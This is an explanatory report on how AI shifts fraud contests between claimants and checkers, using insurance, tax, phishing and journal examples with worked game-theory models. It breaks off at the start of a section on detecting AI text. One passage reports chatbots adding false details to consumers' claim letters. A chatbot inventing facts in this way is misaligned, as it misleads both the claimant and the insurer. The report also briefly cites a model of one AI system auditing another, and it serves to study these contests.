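# Whether AI favors attackers or defenders in fraud and adjudication contests

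## What are these contests, and what would it mean for one side to win?

A driver sends an insurer a photograph of a dented car and asks for the cost of the repair. The insurer has not seen the car, so it has to decide whether to pay based on the photograph, the claim form and whatever else it knows about the driver. Tax offices, benefit agencies, schools, journals, courts and email providers make the same kind of decision about tax returns, applications, essays, manuscripts, legal filings and messages. Most of these submissions are honest, but some are not. Generative AI, software that produces text, images and other media on request, has made dishonest submissions easier to produce. AI has also made submissions easier to check, and it is unclear which side gains more.

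In these contests, a claimant submits something for a decision, and a checker decides whether to accept it. A claimant who submits something false or forbidden for gain is an attacker, and the checker is then the defender. Autotrade.ie's *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims* reports examples from the British insurer Admiral of what attackers do with car photographs. In one, someone had digitally added damage to the rear of a vehicle. In another, a damaged car appeared a second time with a different number plate so that its owner could claim twice. Attackers can also exaggerate real damage, which is subtler than inventing it. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a guide from the law firm Debevoise, shows a photograph of minor car damage beside a copy that AI has "enhanced".

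The insurer could send an engineer to look at the car. This is an audit, a costly closer look at one submission that may reveal the truth. Insurers cannot afford to audit every claim, so they first run claims through a detector, a rule or model that scores submissions and flags those above a threshold. Flagging the driver whose car really has the dent is a false positive, and paying for the forged dent is a false negative.

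### Why most flagged claims can be honest

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000,000 claims in a year and 1% of them are fraudulent. The share of all submissions that are dishonest is called the base rate. The insurer's detector catches 95% of the fraudulent claims and flags 2% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
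| Total | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 29,300 flagged claims, 9,500 are frauds, so the detector's precision (the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent) is about 32%. About two-thirds of the people under suspicion have done nothing wrong, because honest claimants outnumber attackers by 99 to one and even a small error rate flags many of them.

Write b for the base rate, t for the share of frauds caught and f for the share of honest claims flagged. Then

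precision = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f)

Raising t hardly helps, since catching every fraud would lift precision only from 32% to 34%. Halving f to 1% would lift precision to 49%, and to reach 90% the insurer would need an f of about 0.1%. The base rate matters just as much. With the original detector, precision is 84% where one claim in ten is fraudulent and under 5% where one in a thousand is.

Published accuracy figures often leave f, the false positive rate, almost unknown. Heiding and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, tested how well large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read and write text, recognize phishing, email that tricks people into giving up passwords or money. In the larger test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged no legitimate ones. But the test contained 363 phishing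 emails and only 18 legitimate ones. A detector that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate mail would still make no errors on 18 legitimate emails about one time in twenty. At a 1% base rate, only about 6% of the emails that detector flagged would be phishing.

### Four yardsticks for winning

The study of war offers a measure for such contests called the offense-defense balance, which is how much one side must spend to offset a given amount of spending by the other. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it for armies by comparing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the idea to hacking, defining the balance as the relative investment needed to win. If the insurer must spend five dollars on checking to neutralize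 one dollar's worth of forged photographs, the balance favors attackers.

A ratio of totals can hide what the next dollar does. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a model of AI in cybersecurity, compares marginal effects instead:

R = (∂q/∂a) / (−∂q/∂d)

Here q is the level of insecurity, a is the attacker's investment in AI and d is the defender's. When R is above 1, another unit of offensive AI raises insecurity by more than another unit of defensive AI lowers it. Which side AI favors may change as both sides spend more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) found that, in simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through software flaws, growing investment favors offense while spending is low and defense once it is high enough. Some spending also helps both sides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools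 for finding software vulnerabilities, which intruders can use as well.

All of this assumes some agreement on what counts as success. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) notes that "offense-defense balance" can refer to expense, the extent of damage, coercion, or inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. He concludes that defining a single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable. That seems right for insurance claims and tax returns too, where at least four measures of success matter.

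The most familiar measure is losses, or what the checker pays out on dishonest claims for each dollar it pays on honest ones. Dividing by honest payments means that losses don't appear to worsen just because an insurer has grown. The next measure is the burden of checking, which includes spending on detectors, investigators and audits, as well as the work that checkers pass on to claimants. For example, Debevoise suggests that insurers ask for several photographs from different angles and distances, with a reference object to show scale, which would give every honest driver a little more work.

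Harm to honest claimants is separate from either. A false positive can mean delay, refusal or an accusation. The British insurer Aviva (2026) describes home insurance customers who exaggerated part of an otherwise legitimate claim and had the entire claim rejected. An honest household that an insurer wrongly put in that group could lose everything it was owed. Forgery can also hurt people whose claims no detector has wrongly flagged. Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Generative AI Paradox* that once convincing fakes are common, people can dismiss authentic evidence as fake. An investigator at the claims firm Woodgate & Clark has already voiced this worry about genuine footage (O’Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark’s Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*).

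The last measure is access, meaning whether the channel stays open to everyone entitled to use it. A checker can always reduce its losses by refusing to hear from strangers. In 2023, the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily closed submissions because it was receiving so many machine-written stories.

AI can move these measures in opposite directions. Suppose that every claim to the insurer in the earlier example is for $2,000, and that an audit costs $100 and always finds the truth. Then both sides adopt AI. Frauds double to 20,000, while honest claims stay at 990,000. The insurer installs a stricter detector that catches 98% of frauds but flags 6% of honest claims, and automation cuts the cost of an audit to $20. The insurer also stops accepting photographs by email or post and accepts only those taken in its own phone app.

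| Yardstick | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud paid per $1,000 of honest claims paid | $0.51 | $0.40 |
| Cost of audits | $2.93 million | $1.58 million |
| Honest claimants flagged | 19,800 | 59,400 |
| Ways to submit a photograph | email, post or app | app only |

The defense has won if we count only the insurer's costs. Losses have fallen by a fifth even though fraud has doubled, and audits cost little more than half what they did. But three times as many honest people are under suspicion, and anyone without a suitable phone now needs help to file a claim.

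A small test of real email services found something similar. Researchers at Teesside University sent 63 phishing emails, written with OpenAI's GPT-4, to accounts on three platforms. Yahoo blocked 90% and Outlook only 4%. When the researchers sent legitimate AI-written emails, Yahoo marked 58–66% as spam and Outlook let them all through. The better filter of the two therefore depends on whether one counts the attacks that get through or the legitimate messages marked as spam.

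### Why counts of detected fraud settle so little

Insurers most often publish the amount of fraud they detected, which measures none of these four things. Detected fraud is the number of frauds committed multiplied by the share caught. The 9,500 detected frauds in the example could come from 10,000 frauds and a catch rate of 95%, or from 19,000 frauds and a catch rate of 50%. The insurer would have paid 500 fraudulent claims in the first case and 9,500 in the second, but it would report the same figure in both.

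A rise in detected fraud is therefore hard to interpret. Admiral detected £86.8 million of fraudulent claims in 2025, up 71% from £50.9 million, and Autotrade.ie reports that the company links the increase to people exaggerating their claims. Another British insurer, Ecclesiastical, credited training and staff development when its fraud detection rate rose from 8.3% to 13.8% over the same period, according to Insurance Times' *Claims director says insurer is ‘committed to tackling fraud’*. More exaggeration or better staff training could explain the rise at either company.

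National totals have the same trouble. The Association of British Insurers (ABI) counted 98,400 fraudulent claims in 2024, up 12%, while their value rose only 2%, to £1.16 billion. In 2025 the pattern reversed: cases fell by 2.7% to 93,900 and value rose by 14% to £1.34 billion, as Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims* reports. Whether fraud got worse in 2025 depends on whether one counts claims or pounds. (Even the baseline moved a little, since the later release puts the 2024 value at £1.18 billion.)

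Some jumps in fraud totals have nothing to do with how people behave. Aviva announced a record £233 million of detected claims fraud for 2025, but that total was the first to include the Direct Line brands, which Aviva had bought that July. The accounting firm BDO put the rise in reported UK fraud and economic crime in 2025 at almost 900%, largely because of five very large cases. Most of that total was money laundering. Totals can also include mistakes. Aviva's figure is for "suspect" claims, and if an insurer wrongly treats an honest claim as fraud and nobody corrects the mistake, the claim is counted in such a total as a success.

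These counts don't include fraud that succeeds. A City of London Police officer quoted in Actuarial Post thinks the detected cases are "likely to be just the tip of the iceberg". The officer may well be right, but we can't work out from the detected cases how much fraud goes undetected.

Many of the figures presented as describing the whole problem come from firms that sell fraud detection. Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* is an opinion survey in which 98% of insurers agreed that AI-powered editing tools are fueling a rise in digital media fraud. SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat* cites an estimate that insurance fraud costs US consumers $308.6 billion a year. That estimate has to include undetected fraud, so its accuracy depends on assumptions about how much goes undetected. Both figures may be right, but both companies benefit when insurers are worried about fraud.

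### Evidence that says more

The most direct way to measure hidden fraud is to audit claims at random, whether or not the detector flagged them. If an insurer audits 2,000 randomly chosen claims and finds 20 frauds, the true base rate probably lies between about 0.6% and 1.5%. The share of those 20 that the detector had flagged gives a rough catch rate. Random audits are expensive, and in this example they inconvenience 1,980 honest people. They also miss any forgery good enough to pass the audit, which matters more as forgeries improve.

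Field experiments can isolate what AI adds to an attack. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* reports one with 7,700 participants. The researchers searched the web for each participant's email address, automatically generated a message tailored to what they found, and compared the results with generic phishing. Personalized messages almost tripled the click rate. The effect was about the same whether humans or LLMs had written the generic emails, so the advantage seems to come almost entirely from the tailoring, not from better prose. However, a click doesn't always lead to a loss, and this kind of experiment measures both sides at one moment, before either has adjusted to the other.

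The best baseline for measuring how much attackers already use AI is data from before LLMs were widely available. Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the email security company Barracuda to study unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025 (Barracuda, *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, 2025). They assumed that humans wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so any of those that a detector labels as AI-written is a false positive, and the researchers can measure the error rate directly. If a detector flags 1% of the old mail and 30% of the new, then at least 29% of the new mail is AI-written, provided that human writing has not drifted toward the machine style. Barracuda sells email protection, which is a reason for caution, but this method leaves less room for bias than a survey does. The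 estimate covers only mail that Barracuda caught, so it is little evidence of how often AI helps a message get past a filter.

### Three ways claimants use AI

Fabricating evidence gets most of the attention. Ferrara observes that many institutions built their procedures for a world in which certain proofs were informative because they were hard to fabricate. A photograph of a crumpled bumper used to be decent evidence because faking one took skill. Aviva reports a growing number of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance. In the worked example, good fabrication lowers t, the share of frauds caught. It can also defeat an audit that consists of reading more documents, but not one in which an engineer inspects the car.

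Claimants also use AI to write and argue better, and here honest use is harder to separate from dishonest use. *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters* (Hughes, 2026) describes consumers who increasingly use generative AI to navigate insurance claims. With a chatbot's help, a driver who writes poorly may get a fair hearing for the first time. But if the driver asks it to make the letter stronger, the chatbot may add a false detail, and the driver may not notice. Checkers can then infer less from fluent prose about who is careful or credible. In a school, the writing itself is assessed, so having AI do it may be the offense.

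The last use is to increase volume. Ferrara describes how attackers can generate thousands of variants of a message or image and flood reviewers with them. Suppose frauds against the insurer in the original example rise tenfold, to 100,000, while the detector and the number of honest claims stay the same. Precision rises from 32% to 83%, but the number of frauds that get through also rises, from 500 to 5,000, and the insurer has to audit 114,800 flagged claims instead of 29,300. Honest claims can add volume too. If AI makes claiming so easy that they double, the same detector flags 39,600 of them.

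## How do economic models predict cheating and checking will respond to cheaper AI?

The simplest economic account of cheating treats it as a gamble. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to get more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Offenders may have the same motives as other people but face different benefits and costs. Suppose a driver with an undamaged car sends an insurer a forged photograph, gaining $1,000 if it is accepted and paying a $1,000 penalty if it is exposed. If forging costs nothing and the driver cares only about the average result, forging pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%.

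Allingham and Sandmo extended this reasoning to income tax in 1972. In their model, a taxpayer chooses how much income to hide and pays a penalty on whatever an audit uncovers. According to von Simson and Strøm (2010), the model implies that even a taxpayer who dislikes risk will hide some income if the tax rate is higher than the expected penalty rate. For example, suppose income is taxed at 30%, and a taxpayer caught hiding income pays 60% of it instead. The taxpayer will report everything only if the chance of an audit is at least 50%.

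These rules describe the cheat's decision and treat the chance of exposure as fixed. But an insurer chooses how many claims to audit, and its choice depends on how much fraud it expects. The inspection game is the standard model that combines the two decisions.

### Deriving the inspection game

The game needs six quantities:

- G, the gain from an undetected fraud
- F, the penalty for an exposed one
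- k, the cost of forging the evidence
- c, the cost of an audit
- d, here the chance that an audit of a fraudulent claim exposes it
- L, the loss that the insurer avoids by exposing a fraud

Let a be the share of claims that the insurer audits and b the share that are fraudulent. A forger faces exposure with probability a·d. Exposure costs the forger F, escape brings in G, and the forger pays k either way. The expected profit from forging is therefore

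(1 − a·d)·G − a·d·F − k = G − k − a·d·(G + F)

Honesty earns nothing, so forging breaks even when this is zero:

a = (G − k) / (d·(G + F))

The insurer's sum is shorter. An audit costs c, and it saves L if the claim is fraudulent and the audit exposes it, which happens with probability b·d. Auditing breaks even when

b = c / (d·L)

The two sides settle where both break even, because neither can then gain by changing its behavior alone. This is the equilibrium. If the insurer audited more than the break-even rate, nobody would cheat, the audits would find nothing, and the insurer would cut back. If it audited less, everyone willing to cheat would do so, and extra audits would pay for themselves. *Fraudulent Claims and Nitpicky Insurers* (Bourgeon and Picard, 2012) solves a fuller version of this game for insurance. If claimants are neutral about risk, forgery is free, and audits always reveal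 the truth, the paper's equations reduce to the two above.

Oddly, the forger's costs and gains determine how much the insurer audits, and the insurer's costs and losses determine how much fraud there is, with only d affecting both.

Suppose G, L and F are all $1,000, forging costs $100, an audit costs $50 and audits always expose fraud. The insurer then audits 900/2,000 = 45% of claims, and 50/1,000 = 5% of claims are fraudulent. The table shows what happens as AI changes these numbers.

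| | Share audited | Share fraudulent | Audit cost per 1,000 claims | Fraud paid per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 5% | $22,500 | $27,500 |
| Free forgery | 50% | 5% | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Free forgery, $10 audits | 50% | 1% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Free forgery, $50 audits, d = 0.6 | 83% | 8.3% | $41,700 | $41,700 |
| Free forgery, d = 0.4 | no rate deters | all willing cheats | | |

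Making forgery free has little effect. If fraud rose above 5%, audits would save more than they cost, so the insurer would audit more until forging was no longer profitable. The insurer's total cost stays at $50,000, but $2,500 of it shifts from fraud losses to audits. Honest claimants are worse off because the insurer audits 475 of them per 1,000 claims, up from about 428.

Cheaper audits reduce fraud. Becker listed fingerprinting, wiretapping and "computer control" among the technologies that make enforcement cheaper, and AI is another. At $10 an audit, auditing is worthwhile for the insurer even when fraud is much rarer, so the fraudulent share falls to 1%. But the audit rate stays at 50%, so honest claimants face as many audits as before, though each may take less of their time.

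Cheap forgery matters most when it lowers d, the chance that an audit exposes a forgery. In this example, deterring forgers takes at least a 50% chance of exposure. If audits expose only 40% of forgeries, a forger who is certain to be audited still expects to make $1,000 − 0.4 × $2,000 = $200. Making audits free wouldn't help, because forging would be profitable even if the insurer audited every claim.

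Refund claims in online shopping show how this could happen. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute process that relies on digital evidence of what happened to a physical product. Attackers can now fabricate realistic evidence of defects at negligible cost, which lowers k. It also lowers d where the audit consists of looking at the photograph. Platforms and merchants have responded by asking for videos from several angles, which should raise both. Another possible response is to keep tamper-evident records of how a piece of work was produced, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models as reducing the cost of verifying it. These records would also raise d if attackers couldn't forge them.

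### Where the predictions depend on the assumptions

The result that free forgery leaves fraud at 5% holds only if enough people are willing and able to cheat. Suppose forging a convincing photograph takes skill, and only 2% of claims would be fraudulent even if everyone with the skill cheated. A $50 audit would then save only $20 on average, so the insurer would audit nothing and pay every fraudulent claim. If AI gives the skill to more people, fraud rises with their number until it reaches 5%, the point at which an audit saves as much as it costs. Easier forgery can therefore raise fraud substantially in fields where fraud used to be rare because it was difficult.

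The game also assumes that claimants know the odds and act on them. People seem to cheat on their taxes less than expected-utility theory predicts, which von Simson and Strøm describe as a long-standing puzzle. Some people may overestimate the chance of an audit, and others may dislike lying enough to give up the money. Either would make cheap forgery less of a threat to checkers than the formulas imply, as long as those beliefs and scruples lasted.

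Cheating might not settle at a stable rate if people copy one another. *Stochastic compliance—evasion dynamics in tax models* (Mayr, Meddah and Tubikanec, 2026) simulated taxpayers who become honest after audits and dishonest by imitating others. Audits alone led to full compliance, and imitation alone led to full evasion. With both, evasion kept fluctuating instead of settling at either extreme.

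Even two sides that calculate carefully may not reach the equilibrium. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same game to one AI system auditing another and notes that players who adjust gradually generally do not converge on the break-even point. An insurer might cut audits after a year with little fraud, attract more fraud, and then audit heavily again. The 45% and 5% in the example are better read as levels around which behavior might move than as forecasts for any one year.

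The game treats forgery as all or nothing, but a driver can exaggerate several parts of a claim. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), the risk of an audit determines which parts of a submission people fake, and the cost of faking determines how much they exaggerate each one. Auditing repair invoices more often would then eventually stop people from faking them, but would not necessarily make the remaining fakes smaller. This separation no longer holds if bigger lies are easier to detect.

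### Why a checker may have to tolerate fraud

The insurer in the baseline could do better if it could commit in advance to auditing slightly more than 45% of claims. If claimants believed the commitment, nobody would cheat. Auditing 45% of the 950 honest claims would cost about $21,400, compared with the $50,000 that fraud and audits cost together in the equilibrium. But once nobody cheats, each $50 audit finds nothing, so the insurer is tempted to stop. Claimants who expect it to stop will start cheating again.

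Much of the theory of auditing assumes this problem away. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models two parties, only one of whom learns the size of a loss or profit. The other can find out only if someone pays a verification cost. Before the outcome occurs, the parties agree on when to verify it and how much one will pay the other in each case. Economists call this setup costly state verification.

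Townsend showed that under the best fixed rule the parties verify only bad outcomes. In insurance this produces a deductible, where policyholders bear small losses themselves and file no claim, so nobody spends money verifying them. Policyholders gain nothing by lying under such a contract, because the payment is the same for every unverified outcome. Cheaper verification should make smaller losses worth insuring. Townsend also found that random audits can beat a fixed rule, which gives some support for auditing a randomly selected share of claims. But his model assumes that verification is always accurate, and convincing forgeries make that assumption less realistic.

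Picard (1996), in *Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud*, found that the equilibrium in a competitive insurance market depends on whether insurers can credibly commit to their audit strategy. As Bourgeon and Picard summarize the basic result, an insurer that can commit should deter fraud completely, while one that can't will always face some. The 5% in the example remains because the insurer would otherwise have no reason to audit. A reputation for toughness can help an insurer commit, as can handing investigations to an independent agent or to an agency that several insurers share.

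Some ways to make audits credible come at the expense of honest people. An audit may uncover a reason to pay an honest customer less, such as an exclusion in the small print. Bourgeon and Picard found that insurers that can't commit benefit from using some of these reasons, because audits then save money even when the claim is honest. If q is the average fraction that the insurer cuts from an audited honest claim, and audits always reveal fraud, their model implies that

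b = (c − q·L) / (L·(1 − q))

If audits cost $50 and claims are $1,000, cutting payouts on audited honest claims by 3% lowers the fraudulent share of claims from 5% to about 2%, and cutting them by 5% eliminates fraud. Policyholders as a group can gain because less fraud means lower premiums, but the honest customers whose payouts are cut bear the cost. An insurer that could commit to an audit policy in advance would have no reason to make these cuts.

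Wrongful punishment can have a similar effect. A thesis described in Institut Louis Bachelier's *How effective is the fight against insurance fraud?* found that the risk of mistakenly punishing honest policyholders can make the threat of an audit credible. It can also discourage people from reporting genuine damage. A fall in claims payouts might then partly reflect honest people not filing claims, which a count of detected fraud would miss.

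Auditing honest customers can cost an insurer money, for example if some of them leave. The game in Agarwal and colleagues includes a cost for each honest case audited. If that cost were $50 here, an audit would break even only when 100/1,050 = 9.5% of claims were fraudulent. Making audits less unpleasant could therefore reduce fraud even if they became no cheaper or more accurate.

### Penalties and attackers out of reach

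A higher penalty F costs the insurer nothing when nobody cheats, but it may not reduce fraud. In the inspection game, doubling the penalty to $2,000 lowers the audit rate from 45% to 30% and leaves fraud at 5%, because the insurer responds to better deterrence by auditing less. Agarwal and colleagues point out the same tradeoff. A higher penalty is more clearly useful to an insurer that can commit to its audits, because it can then deter the same fraud with fewer audits.

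When audits reveal little, only a larger penalty can restore deterrence. With free forgery and d at 0.4, F would have to rise from $1,000 to at least $1,500, and even then the insurer would have to audit every claim. Courts may refuse such penalties, and some forgers couldn't pay them. Larger penalties also do more harm to honest claimants whom the insurer wrongly punishes.

Many attackers face no penalty because they are anonymous or live abroad. If F is zero, the required audit rate becomes (G − k)/(d·G), and a forger whose attempt fails loses only the cost of the forgery, which hardly mattered in the baseline. For a forger who spends $100 to gain $1,000, forging stays profitable until the chance of exposure reaches 90%. If forging is free, the insurer has to expose every attempt, and even then the forger loses nothing by trying.

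The open-source project cURL faced a similar situation when AI made it easy to write plausible reports of security flaws, which the project paid for. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), AI-generated reports made up about 20% of submissions in 2025, while the share of all reports that were valid fell to roughly 5%. The maintainer considered dropping the rewards. That would reduce G instead of raising F and would work against anonymous submitters, but honest researchers would lose their payment too.

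### When honest submissions get less attention

In models that include generative AI, the checker often withdraws instead of auditing more. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) gives an example in which someone writes to a busy reader. AI cuts the effort of writing a strong letter from 4 units to 1. Half of the strong letters are misleading with or without AI, but the reader's attention falls from 2/3 to 1/6, and the sender ends up worse off.

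The chance that a letter is read falls by the same factor as the effort of writing it. A sender with little to offer will write a strong letter only if the chance of being read justifies the effort, and when letters take little effort, a small chance is enough. If there is no penalty for misleading them, readers keep such letters in check by ignoring more letters, including good ones. An insurer can't lawfully ignore five claims out of six, so this outcome seems more likely for job applications, pitches and unsolicited email than for insurance.

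In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) reached a related result for journals. Researchers in the model know the quality of their work, an editor decides how closely to review each submission, and reviewers volunteer time according to how much science they expect it to establish. Ambitious projects used to be hard for weak researchers to imitate. As research gets cheaper to produce, the editor has to demand more ambitious work to tell strong researchers from weak ones, and reviewing that work uses up scarce reviewer time. Beyond some point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even though the editor follows the best possible rule. Reviewers can make the loss worse by giving less time.

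In Achim's model, cheaper production can reduce verified knowledge more because the editor can't observe quality directly than because volume rises. If the editor could observe quality, cheaper production would never have this effect. Better verification tools and more informative early screening both help. Cheaper research also saves real resources even when journals verify less of it, so the model doesn't imply that society is worse off overall.

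Honest people may also leave, perhaps suddenly. In *Certification under Cheap Generation*, Bichler and Gopal (2026) assume that the value of a journal's endorsement depends on the share of endorsed papers that are genuine. Suppose that 100 genuine authors will submit only if that share is at least 70%. If the journal also endorses 40 worthless papers, the share is 71% and all 100 stay. If it endorses 45, the share is 69% and all 100 leave, making the endorsement worthless. Real authors differ, but Bichler and Gopal found that sudden collapse can occur under more general conditions. They also found that a journal gains more from committing to ignore polish as polish becomes easier to produce.

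### Fixed audit staff and growing volume

In the inspection game, the insurer can buy as many audits as it wants, but a real insurer has a limited number of investigators, and hiring more takes time. Suppose the baseline insurer has staff for 480 audits and receives 1,000 claims. It audits 48% of them, so a lone forger loses about $60 on average. If AI makes filing easier and honest claims double, the audit rate drops to 24% and the forger earns $420 on average, even though forgery has become neither cheaper nor more convincing. To restore the old rate on the same budget, the insurer would need each audit to cost half as much.

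Attackers can also overwhelm a fixed audit staff by acting together. If 300 people forge claims on top of the original 1,000, the audit rate falls to 37% and each of the 300 gains about $160 on average. Forging is worthwhile only if enough others do it too. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) designs audit policies for benefits and credit, including policies for limited audit budgets, and assumes that people settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the checker. That assumption is pessimistic, but it seems sensible where a tutorial or an AI tool could bring in many attackers at once.

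A checker that can't afford to deter everyone may deter no one if it spreads its audits evenly. *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026) models a tax authority that commits to a policy but lacks the budget for full deterrence. Suppose that each dollar of evaded tax costs a firm two dollars if an audit exposes it. The authority then has to audit half of the reports in any group to keep that group honest. With 1,000 firms and 200 audits, an even spread gives every firm a 20% chance of an audit, and all of them underreport. In the standard case, the authority should instead audit half of the reports below a cutoff, chosen so that the 400 least profitable firms report truthfully. The other 600 report exactly the cutoff profit and pay tax on that amount.

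If the authority audits some kinds of business less than others, firms will misdescribe themselves to get into the lenient group. Hämäläinen and colleagues found that to stop this, the authority has to verify every report below the highest cutoff, using either a full audit or a cheaper check of how the firm classified itself. These checks can be partly automated, but they still cost something, and sometimes that cost exceeds the savings from treating groups differently.

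A single submission can also contain more statements. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a checker that tests a few randomly chosen statements in a document. If 2 of 40 statements are false and the checker tests 5, the document passes about 76% of the time. An attacker who needs only one false statement can make it harder to find by adding true ones. Five tests have an even chance of finding one false statement among 10, but the checker would need 40 tests for the same chance among 80. If the number of false statements grows in proportion to the document's length, however, five tests work almost as well as before.

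Repeated checks help when the same claimant returns, but they do little against an attacker who uses a new name each time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and detects a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 32% in one year and 69% over three. Doubling the inspections would raise the yearly figure to 64%, while perfect detection would raise it only to 40%, although the book recommends better detection and better targeting over more auditors. Automation therefore has to be justified here by its low cost.

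Checkers can reduce the volume of submissions directly. *The Price of Submission* (2026) treats fees, early screening and extra reviewers as partial substitutes, because better screening or more reviewers reduce the fee a journal needs to charge. A fee limits how many papers arrive, but doesn't ensure that anyone reviews them carefully. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, compared fees with limits on submissions per author and found that a fee producing the same workload as a quota can price some authors out entirely. Quotas let those authors submit, but turn away strong work from authors who have more of it than the quota allows.

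A good detector would reduce the workload of the insurer's staff more than any of these measures. The detector in the earlier insurance example catches 95% of frauds and flags 2% of honest claims. If the insurer audits only flagged claims, at $50 each, auditing breaks even when 5% of flagged claims are fraudulent, which corresponds to fraud in only about 0.11% of all claims. To give forgers the 45% chance of exposure that deters them in the baseline, the insurer would need to audit 47% of flagged claims, or about 1% of all claims. These figures depend on new forgeries setting off the detector as often as old ones did. If attackers learned to evade it and its catch rate fell below 45%, even auditing every flagged claim would not deter them.

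## Can a detector keep up with cheats who adapt to it?

A detector's catch rate describes the frauds its designers tested it on. Once attackers learn what sets it off, they change their submissions and the rate falls. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this for spam as a game between a classifier, which labels emails, and an adversary, who rewrites spam to get it through. The classifier scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks an email if the total is too high. The adversary loses one unit for each harmless word added and gains 20 for each spam that gets through, so it can add up to 20 words to an email without a net loss.

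The researchers tried this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. They also tried a version in which the adversary replaced words with synonyms.

| | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original spam | 94 | 2 |
| Words added, old filter | 481 | 2 |
| Words added, revised filter | 93 | 0 |
| Synonyms, old filter | 408 | 2 |
| Synonyms, revised filter | 164 | 1 |

For each email, the revised filter calculates how likely it is that a spammer produced it by disguising a different message. This undid all the damage from added words but only part of the damage from synonyms.

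The revised filter did well partly because it was updated last. Its designers knew the adversary's options and costs, while the adversary was still trying to beat the old filter. When both sides kept adapting in the version with added words, they never settled into stable strategies. Harmless words looked suspicious once spammers had used them, so spammers dropped them. The words then looked harmless again and spammers went back to them, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

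### When the rule is public

In many contests the claimant moves last. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a "Jury" that publishes a rule and a "Contestant" who then changes his submission, with some effort or expense, to satisfy it. The Jury wants to judge the original submission correctly. The paper's example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, which predicts success at school. Parents who know this can fill the attic with unread books. They haven't lied, but the school can no longer learn much from the number of books.

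Suppose an insurer scores the evidence for each $1,000 claim from 0 to 100. Before anyone adapts to the scoring, genuine claims are spread evenly between 60 and 100, and false ones score below 60. Anyone can raise a score for $50 a point, honest claimants with more photographs or an engineer's letter and attackers with forgeries. Nobody will pay more than $1,000 to collect $1,000, so nobody will buy more than 20 points.

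| Score required | False claims that get in | Average cost to a genuine claimant |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | those scoring 40 to 60 | $0 |
| 70 | those scoring 50 to 60 | $63 |
| 80 | none | $250 |

If the insurer requires a score of 80, it rejects every false claim and still pays every genuine one. But a driver whose real dent scores 65 has to spend $750 to collect $1,000. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for costs of roughly this kind, the Jury can do nearly as well as possible with a threshold adjusted for what people will pay to reach it.

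If AI halves the price of a point to $25, people will buy up to 40 points. The insurer then has to require a perfect score of 100 to keep out false claims, and the average cost to a genuine claimant doubles to $500. Below $25 a point, no threshold keeps out all false claims. The example assumes that real and forged evidence cost the same. If AI makes only forgery cheaper, honest claimants do worse than this. Audits help honest claimants because the risk of exposure adds to the price of forged evidence but not real evidence.

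Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost to deserving people the "social burden". They proved, under fairly general assumptions about costs, that any gain in accuracy over the naive threshold (60 here) increases this burden. This burden can also fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and the gap widens as accuracy rises. Credit scoring already works somewhat like this, since people who would repay their loans open extra credit lines just to improve their scores. Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should often choose a threshold between the naive one and the most accurate one. For the insurer, that might mean setting the threshold at 70 and paying some false claims.

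Real submissions have many features, and people can change them in many ways. Hardt and colleagues showed that when the costs of these changes can follow any pattern, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), it is also intractable to find a rule that is only the best among similar rules. These are worst-case results, and rough methods can still be useful. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when its assumptions about spammers' costs were wrong and there was little gaming.

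### The limit on detecting AI text

Raising a threshold works only if honest and dishonest submissions differ in a way the detector can measure. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* how well the best possible detector could separate AI text from human text.

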